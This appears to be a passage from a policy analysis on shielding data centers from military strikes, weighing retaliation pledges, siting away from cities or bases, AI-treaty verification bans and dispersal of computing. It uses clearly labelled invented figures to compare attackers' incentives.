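Nobody has published a count of how many Russian data centers stand beside military sites and how many stand apart, and without one the list of hits can mislead. In an invented example, a country has 180 data centers away from military sites and 20 beside them, and an enemy hits four of the first group and one of the second. Newspapers would report that four of the five sites hit were civilian, with no soldiers nearby. Yet the risk was 2.2 percent for the separate sites, less than half the 5 percent for those beside the military. The comparison is also fragile with so few hits, because one more or one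 fewer beside a military site would change the 5 percent to 10 percent or zero.

The Russian victims were also far from typical, because Ukraine chose the largest sites of the largest companies. In the earlier model, those would be the last to benefit from separation. With its invented figures for a data center on civilian land (s = 0.8, c = 20, p = 0.5), a strike in peacetime (R = 100) is worthwhile only if the site is worth more than 87.5 to the attacker. In a war (R = 20), the threshold falls to 37.5. Suppose military work adds 40 to a site's value.

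| Site (invented numbers) | Value without military work | Attacked in peacetime? | Attacked in war? | Value with military work | Attacked in peacetime? | Attacked in war? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small web host | 30 | No | No | 70 | No | Yes |
| Large national cloud | 60 | No | Yes | 100 | Yes | Yes |

Keeping out military work protects a large cloud provider in peacetime and a small hosting company in war, but it doesn't protect a large provider in war, which was Yandex's situation. The October strikes are therefore good evidence that a company much of a country depends on can't rely on its civilian character once its government is at war. They provide little evidence about smaller companies, or about a peacetime attack by a rival that is still trying to avoid a war.

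Like Iran's strikes on American data centers in the Gulf, these strikes do not test the tripwire because they came after war had begun, in this case in its fifth year. The presence of soldiers did not deter attacks in this war. In August Ukrainian missiles hit Russian command posts in occupied Donetsk and killed 20 officers, according to the independent Russian outlet Mediazona. On October 9, the day of the Kaluga strike, Ukraine confirmed attacks on Russian missile facilities. If Yandex had kept its servers on a Russian base, they would have been next to the kind of target Ukraine was already trying to destroy.

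A base might have had better air defences, though. The Yandex sites were both separate from the military and poorly protected, so it is hard to tell which mattered more. The two tend to go together. In PBS's *Ukraine takes aim at Russia's economy and morale*, the Russia expert Mark Galeotti said the Wildberries warehouses were "not especially secured" because they were not military targets. The Russian military blogger Alexander Kots took the lack of disruption at Sberbank as proof that an owner can protect its own buildings. But Sberbank had two other data centers and was still building the one that was targeted, so its services might have survived without any protection.

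Moscow had already tried to make the owners responsible for protection. A decree Putin signed in late August lets the government take temporary control of critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it adequately, including from drones, according to The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*. After the first strikes, the digital ministry began talks with the defence ministry about guarding data centers, and the governor of Kemerovo, in Siberia, suggested putting them in disused open-pit mines.

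## Proposals that seek protection without co-location

The data centers that Yandex lost were not located with the army and had little other protection. A government that wants to protect such sites without moving them onto bases could promise to retaliate for an attack on them wherever they are. It could also regulate what they are built next to, or encourage companies to spread their computing so widely that no single building is worth attacking. Of these, only the promise works as a tripwire, because it makes an attacker expect retaliation.

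### A declared commitment to retaliate

After Iran's strikes in March 2026, Emily Harding, who directs the technology program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposed that Washington announce it will view an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States. She argues that a company can hire guards and analysts and copy its customers' data, but has no air defences or spy agencies. She doesn't expect the law to help much, because she thinks Iran and Russia are unlikely to care whether a company is a combatant. She would leave the list of companies vague, to protect many of them "while not tying the U.S. government's hands", and would have the government answer the first attack with decisive force.

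In the earlier model, a believable promise raises p, the chance of retaliation, without giving an attacker a new military reason to strike, because the data center stays where it is and does the same work. For a site abroad, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 was enough to deter the strike, but the side effects of a base made the strike worthwhile again. A promise can also cover hundreds of buildings at once, and it takes no resources until somebody tests it.

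The proposal commits Washington to little, which is also a reason to doubt it. Schelling thought the Berlin garrison was convincing because the Western governments could not easily walk away, but Harding wants a similar effect from a government that still can. Tomz's respondents punished a president for breaking an explicit threat. A president who had never said which companies were critical could claim that the damaged one wasn't, and an attacker can work that out in advance. Decisive force would settle the doubt, but only after a first attack, which the attacker would choose. If that attack were a drone burning a single generator, Washington would have to bomb a country over minor damage or show that its promise has limits.

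Even a doubtful promise may be enough, though. Suppose the chance of retaliation is 0.95 if Washington means what it said and 0.5 if it doesn't. Deterring a strike on a civilian site abroad requires a chance of retaliation above 0.6, so the attacker only has to think it about 22 percent likely that Washington is serious (0.5 + 0.45 × 0.22 ≈ 0.6). For a base with side effects, which requires 0.86, the attacker has to think it 80 percent likely.

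The promise could also make the companies look like better targets. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* points out that hitting an American technology company brings Iran an added benefit, because these companies drive the growth of the US stock market. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, made the same point to CNN in late November 2026, saying that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet". An official statement that these companies are critical would confirm his view. If it raised the site's value from 100 to 120, the attacker would have to think it 58 percent likely that Washington was serious to be deterred. Harding's refusal to publish a list limits this problem, but it leaves the loophole for presidents.

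The United States has already made a similar promise to Qatar. In September 2025, after an Israeli strike in Doha killed six people, President Trump signed an executive order titled *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar*. The order commits the United States to regard an armed attack on Qatar's "territory, sovereignty, or critical infrastructure" as a threat to US peace and security. A large data center there would presumably count as critical infrastructure.

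Lawyers and analysts doubted the order for several reasons. Just Security's *Some Questions About Trump’s Order Pledging to Defend Qatar’s Security* compares its wording to that of American treaties with NATO, Japan, South Korea and the Philippines, but the Senate approved those treaties, while Congress had no formal role in the order. Carrying it out would almost certainly require Congress to act. It is also unclear whether the order binds the United States under international law. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to a public statement that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the Pacific, because a one-sided promise binds a state that intends to be bound. The Qatar order's statement that the United States "shall" act could be a sign of that intention.

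But a legal obligation would not stop a president from changing his mind. CSIS's *Why Trump’s Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* notes that the next president can easily reverse the order, and The Algemeiner's *Trump Order Pledges US Will Defend Qatar in Event of Attack* adds that it is unclear what would compel the United States to honour it. PBS's *Trump signs an executive order vowing to defend Qatar* reports that the pledge's scope was in question from the start. A promise about data centers would have the same weaknesses if a president made it alone. Congress could strengthen it by writing it into law, but that would limit the government's options, which Harding wants to avoid.

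Five months after Trump signed the order, Iran began attacking the Gulf states that host American forces, including Qatar. *Iran and Gaza conflicts teach Gulf states a hard-power lesson* (Quilliam and Alexander, 2026) concluded that Gulf states should no longer rely on American security guarantees. This is sensible advice for a government that might be drawn into another American war. But, as with the Amazon strikes, the attacks came during a war that Washington had started, so they are a poor test of how well a guarantee would work in peacetime.

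Washington has not publicly adopted Harding's idea. Around the end of March, the Revolutionary Guards threatened to destroy facilities of 18 technology companies "in exchange for every assassination" of an Iranian leader. An unnamed White House official replied that the American military "is and was prepared to curtail any attacks by Iran", according to NDTV's *'US Forces Ready'*. The official was claiming that attacks would fail, and did not mention any penalty for trying. Rezaei's threat in November applied only if the United States struck Iran again, and a promise to retaliate can do little to deter attacks once the two countries are fighting.

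The promise protects civilians only if it prevents an attack, since the data center would still stand beside the same houses and serve the same hospitals. Harding's two other proposals could reduce the harm from an attack. She wants Washington to share intelligence with the companies sooner, which could give them time to evacuate staff and move customers' work. She also suggests that the government act as a backup insurer if ordinary policies do not cover acts of war. RUSI argues that strikes on data centers serve Iran partly by discouraging foreign companies from operating in the Gulf. Companies with government insurance would be less likely to leave, so a strike would achieve less. But the insurance would also encourage companies to build in places that private insurers consider too dangerous, leaving Washington with more data centers to defend.

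### Distance from cities and distance from bases

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large AI data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos and command posts during the Cold War. They call this principle city avoidance. It is meant to keep cities out of the crossfire if somebody attacks the data centers, and they do not claim that it would prevent an attack.

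Hendrycks and colleagues want data centers to stay vulnerable, because mutual assured AI malfunction depends on rivals being able to sabotage an AI project. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that each superpower remained open to retaliation, and they suggest similar understandings against fortifying data centers. A tripwire has nearly the opposite purpose, since it is meant to deter attacks on the data center. In the model, a strike that endangers fewer civilians does the attacker less political harm. If this lowers c from 20 to 10 for a site abroad, the attacker's gain rises from 10 to 20. The chance of retaliation might also fall, because few people would die. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept this weaker deterrence because they worry more about a strike that kills thousands and starts a wider war, but a government that only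 wants to keep its data centers would have to count it as a drawback.

Remoteness also makes a data center easier to attack. Stokel-Walker reports in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of his *Scientific American* article, that a data center can look like an easy target from the air because it is huge, full of expensive equipment and often far from anything else. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which studies data centers, told him that operators can build screens around generators and ventilation units and hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance. They can also install radar, cameras and radio sensors to detect drones. But aviation law usually forbids them to jam a drone or shoot it down without official permission, so a private operator may detect an attack but be unable to stop it.

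How much remoteness helps civilians depends on what the data center does. Few customers would notice the loss of a center that only trains models, so moving it away from houses protects most of the civilians at risk. But losing a center that a country's banks and hospitals rely on would cause much the same disruption wherever it was.

Missile silos also show that a site can be far from people without being far from the armed forces. America's silos stand in thinly populated parts of the Great Plains, but the Air Force runs them. A data center can likewise be near or far from people, whether or not it is near the armed forces.

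| | Near many civilians | Far from most civilians |
|---|---|---|
| On a military site | Some of the sites considered at Fort Bragg | Dugway Proving Ground |
| Away from military sites | The planned center in Ypsilanti Township | A commercial campus in open country |

Avoiding cities favours locations away from them (the right-hand column), whether or not they are on military sites, so Dugway would satisfy this criterion. A ban on co-location favours locations off military sites (the bottom row), and the Ypsilanti center would satisfy it.

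Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list a ban on AI data centers at sensitive military facilities among many ways to help countries check that others are keeping an agreement on AI. The United States and China might, for example, agree not to train models above a certain size. Inspectors would then visit data centers, count the chips, install cameras and check for forbidden training runs. Scher and Thiergart's reason for the ban is that a government is less likely to let foreign inspectors in if they might learn military secrets. They think the ban is highly feasible and could be ready in a year or two.

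They also list a rule against mixing AI chips with other computers. Inspectors might estimate what the chips were doing from a building's power use, and other machines that use a lot of power would distort the estimate. A 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also asks governments to avoid such mixing. It would let large data centers stay where they are, in private hands, as long as inspectors could monitor them.

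The ban would not physically protect a data center, but it could remove a reason to attack one. In the earlier example of a commercial center on a base abroad, a strike was worthwhile only if the attacker put the chance of secret military work above 62.5 percent. Regular inspections could bring that estimate close to zero and reassure a rival that nobody was building superintelligence inside. It would also be harder for a state to justify bombing a center that its own inspectors had cleared, so c would rise. The chance of retaliation would be lower than on a base, but the attacker would have less to gain. The ban would support the duty in Article 58 to keep civilian objects away from military objectives, although it would not prevent a data center from being built near a town.

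This idea depends on an agreement that does not exist. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that great powers would give up dangerous AI voluntarily, since their armed forces want exactly those capabilities, and they think a treaty without verification would be ineffective. Scher and Thiergart also insist on verification, but they assume strong political will and say most of the methods they describe need years of research first. Hendrycks and colleagues do want inspections, and they think the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. They speculate that an AI system could one day examine a rival's code on site and report only whether the facility was building a dangerous model.

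Even so, choices about sites today could make a later agreement harder to reach. Any inspection at Fort Bliss during the planned 50-year lease would mean letting foreign officials onto an Army post. The hardened Top Secret campuses that the Army prefers would be even harder to open to inspectors. Separate entrances, which the Air Force plans where it can, would help. American rules on foreign investment in real estate already treat closeness to a base as a security problem. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide, tells developers to check for listed military installations nearby, because these can bring a project under government review.

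### Dispersal

*Gathering Clouds*, an article in War on the Rocks, argues that governments should depend less on any single site. Its author is Microsoft's defence and national security policy lead for Asia and declares a direct commercial interest in governments' use of large commercial clouds. The article starts from the idea of strategic depth, the land behind the front that let the Soviet Union lose a great deal of territory in the Second World War and still rebuild its forces. Long-range drones and missiles have made distance less useful, so the article recommends "digital strategic depth", in which a government spreads its data and computing across several countries, makes sure that work can move when a site fails, and avoids depending on one supplier.

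Ukraine provides the best evidence for dispersal. It put important military software on cloud servers abroad, beyond the reach of Russian missiles. MiroHost, a Ukrainian web-hosting company, had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia before a Russian attack destroyed its Kyiv data center on September 23, 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that about one customer in 20 was affected. By contrast, a fire at a single French data center in 2021 knocked out about 3.6 million websites, according to an earlier War on the Rocks article. MiroHost's success supports dispersal but is weaker evidence for buying from a giant like Microsoft, since a much smaller company managed to disperse.

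Backup copies reduce the chance that an attacker can shut a service down. Suppose a service keeps running as long as one full copy survives, the attacker gains nothing unless it destroys every copy, and each strike succeeds 80 percent of the time. With the other invented figures for a site abroad, the whole attack costs the attacker 70 in peacetime and 30 in war.

| Full copies, each at its own site | Chance of destroying all of them | Attacker's net gain in peacetime | Attacker's net gain in war |
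|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +10 | +50 |
| 2 | 0.64 | −6 | +34 |
| 3 | 0.51 | −19 | +21 |
| 6 | 0.26 | −44 | −4 |

One extra copy is enough in peacetime, but war requires six copies in all. The real numbers would be worse for the defender, because an attacker does gain from partial damage and the sites may all be within its reach, as Amazon's were in the Gulf. CSIS reports that Iran's March list of 29 targets included sites of seven American companies in four countries. Spreading servers among those countries would have given Iran more targets, all within range.

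Copies stored farther away are safer, and those in NATO countries also gain a kind of tripwire. Russia could not bomb MiroHost's backup servers in Poland, the Czech Republic or Slovakia without attacking a NATO member. Dispersing copies within a country would reduce the harm to customers from an attack, but it might also make retaliation a little less likely, because a government has less reason to go to war over one building if the service is barely interrupted.

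But many governments do not want their data abroad, and the Asia Society notes that the Gulf states' data laws limited companies' options during the war. *Gathering Clouds* suggests that encryption can give a state control over data it stores elsewhere, but concedes that foreign partners are not always politically reliable. The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* argues that Gulf states should instead build their own protected clouds and rely less on foreign-owned servers that could become targets. *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (Soliman, 2026) disputes the proposal to move AI work out of the region.

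Training a large AI model is much harder to spread across many sites than running a website. Thousands of chips work on different pieces of data, and after each round they must combine the small corrections they have computed for the model's weights. Scher and Thiergart work out the traffic for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion weights need about 810 gigabytes of corrections per round. A group of 128 chips finishes a round in 6.2 seconds, so it must send and receive about 131 gigabytes every second. When the same chips answer users' questions, the incoming text needs at most about 85 kilobytes a second, roughly 1.5 million times less. A company can therefore run a finished model from almost anywhere, while large training runs tend to stay in a few big data centers.

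Engineers can reduce the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for a hundred or more rounds before sharing its corrections. They can also compress the corrections about 100-fold. If the two savings multiply, the traffic falls to about 13 megabytes a second, which a fast home internet connection could carry. Scher and Thiergart call this a rough estimate. The 2024 experiments they cite found a modest loss of performance in a model of 1.1 billion weights, nearly 400 times smaller than Llama, and researchers had tested the strongest compression only on adjusting existing models. Techniques may well have improved since. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers, using its own fast network, but this doesn't show that a company could spread a training run across dozens of sites.

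The effect of losing a site depends on how the developer divides the work. If each of ten sites holds a full copy of the model, destroying one slows training by roughly a tenth. If each site holds different layers, destroying any one of them stops training until the developer replaces that site. Engineers can easily store copies of a half-trained model in several countries, but they cannot copy the chips. A tenth of Amazon's $11 billion data center in Indiana would still be a target worth more than $1 billion.

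Dispersal can also put more civilians at risk if armed forces share the dispersed facilities. *Gathering Clouds* covers military users, so the suspicion of military use that a shared campus attracts would spread to every building the cloud uses. Putting the data center on a base would confine that suspicion to one site.

Spreading out a training run also makes inspections harder. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could secretly link centers of about 5,000 chips each into one large run, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small sites. The draft treaty would gather chips into fewer places and require owners to report any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A rival that could not measure a scattered project might assume the worst, and if it could not disable the sites, it might turn to the non-AI targets at the top of Hendrycks and colleagues' escalation ladder.
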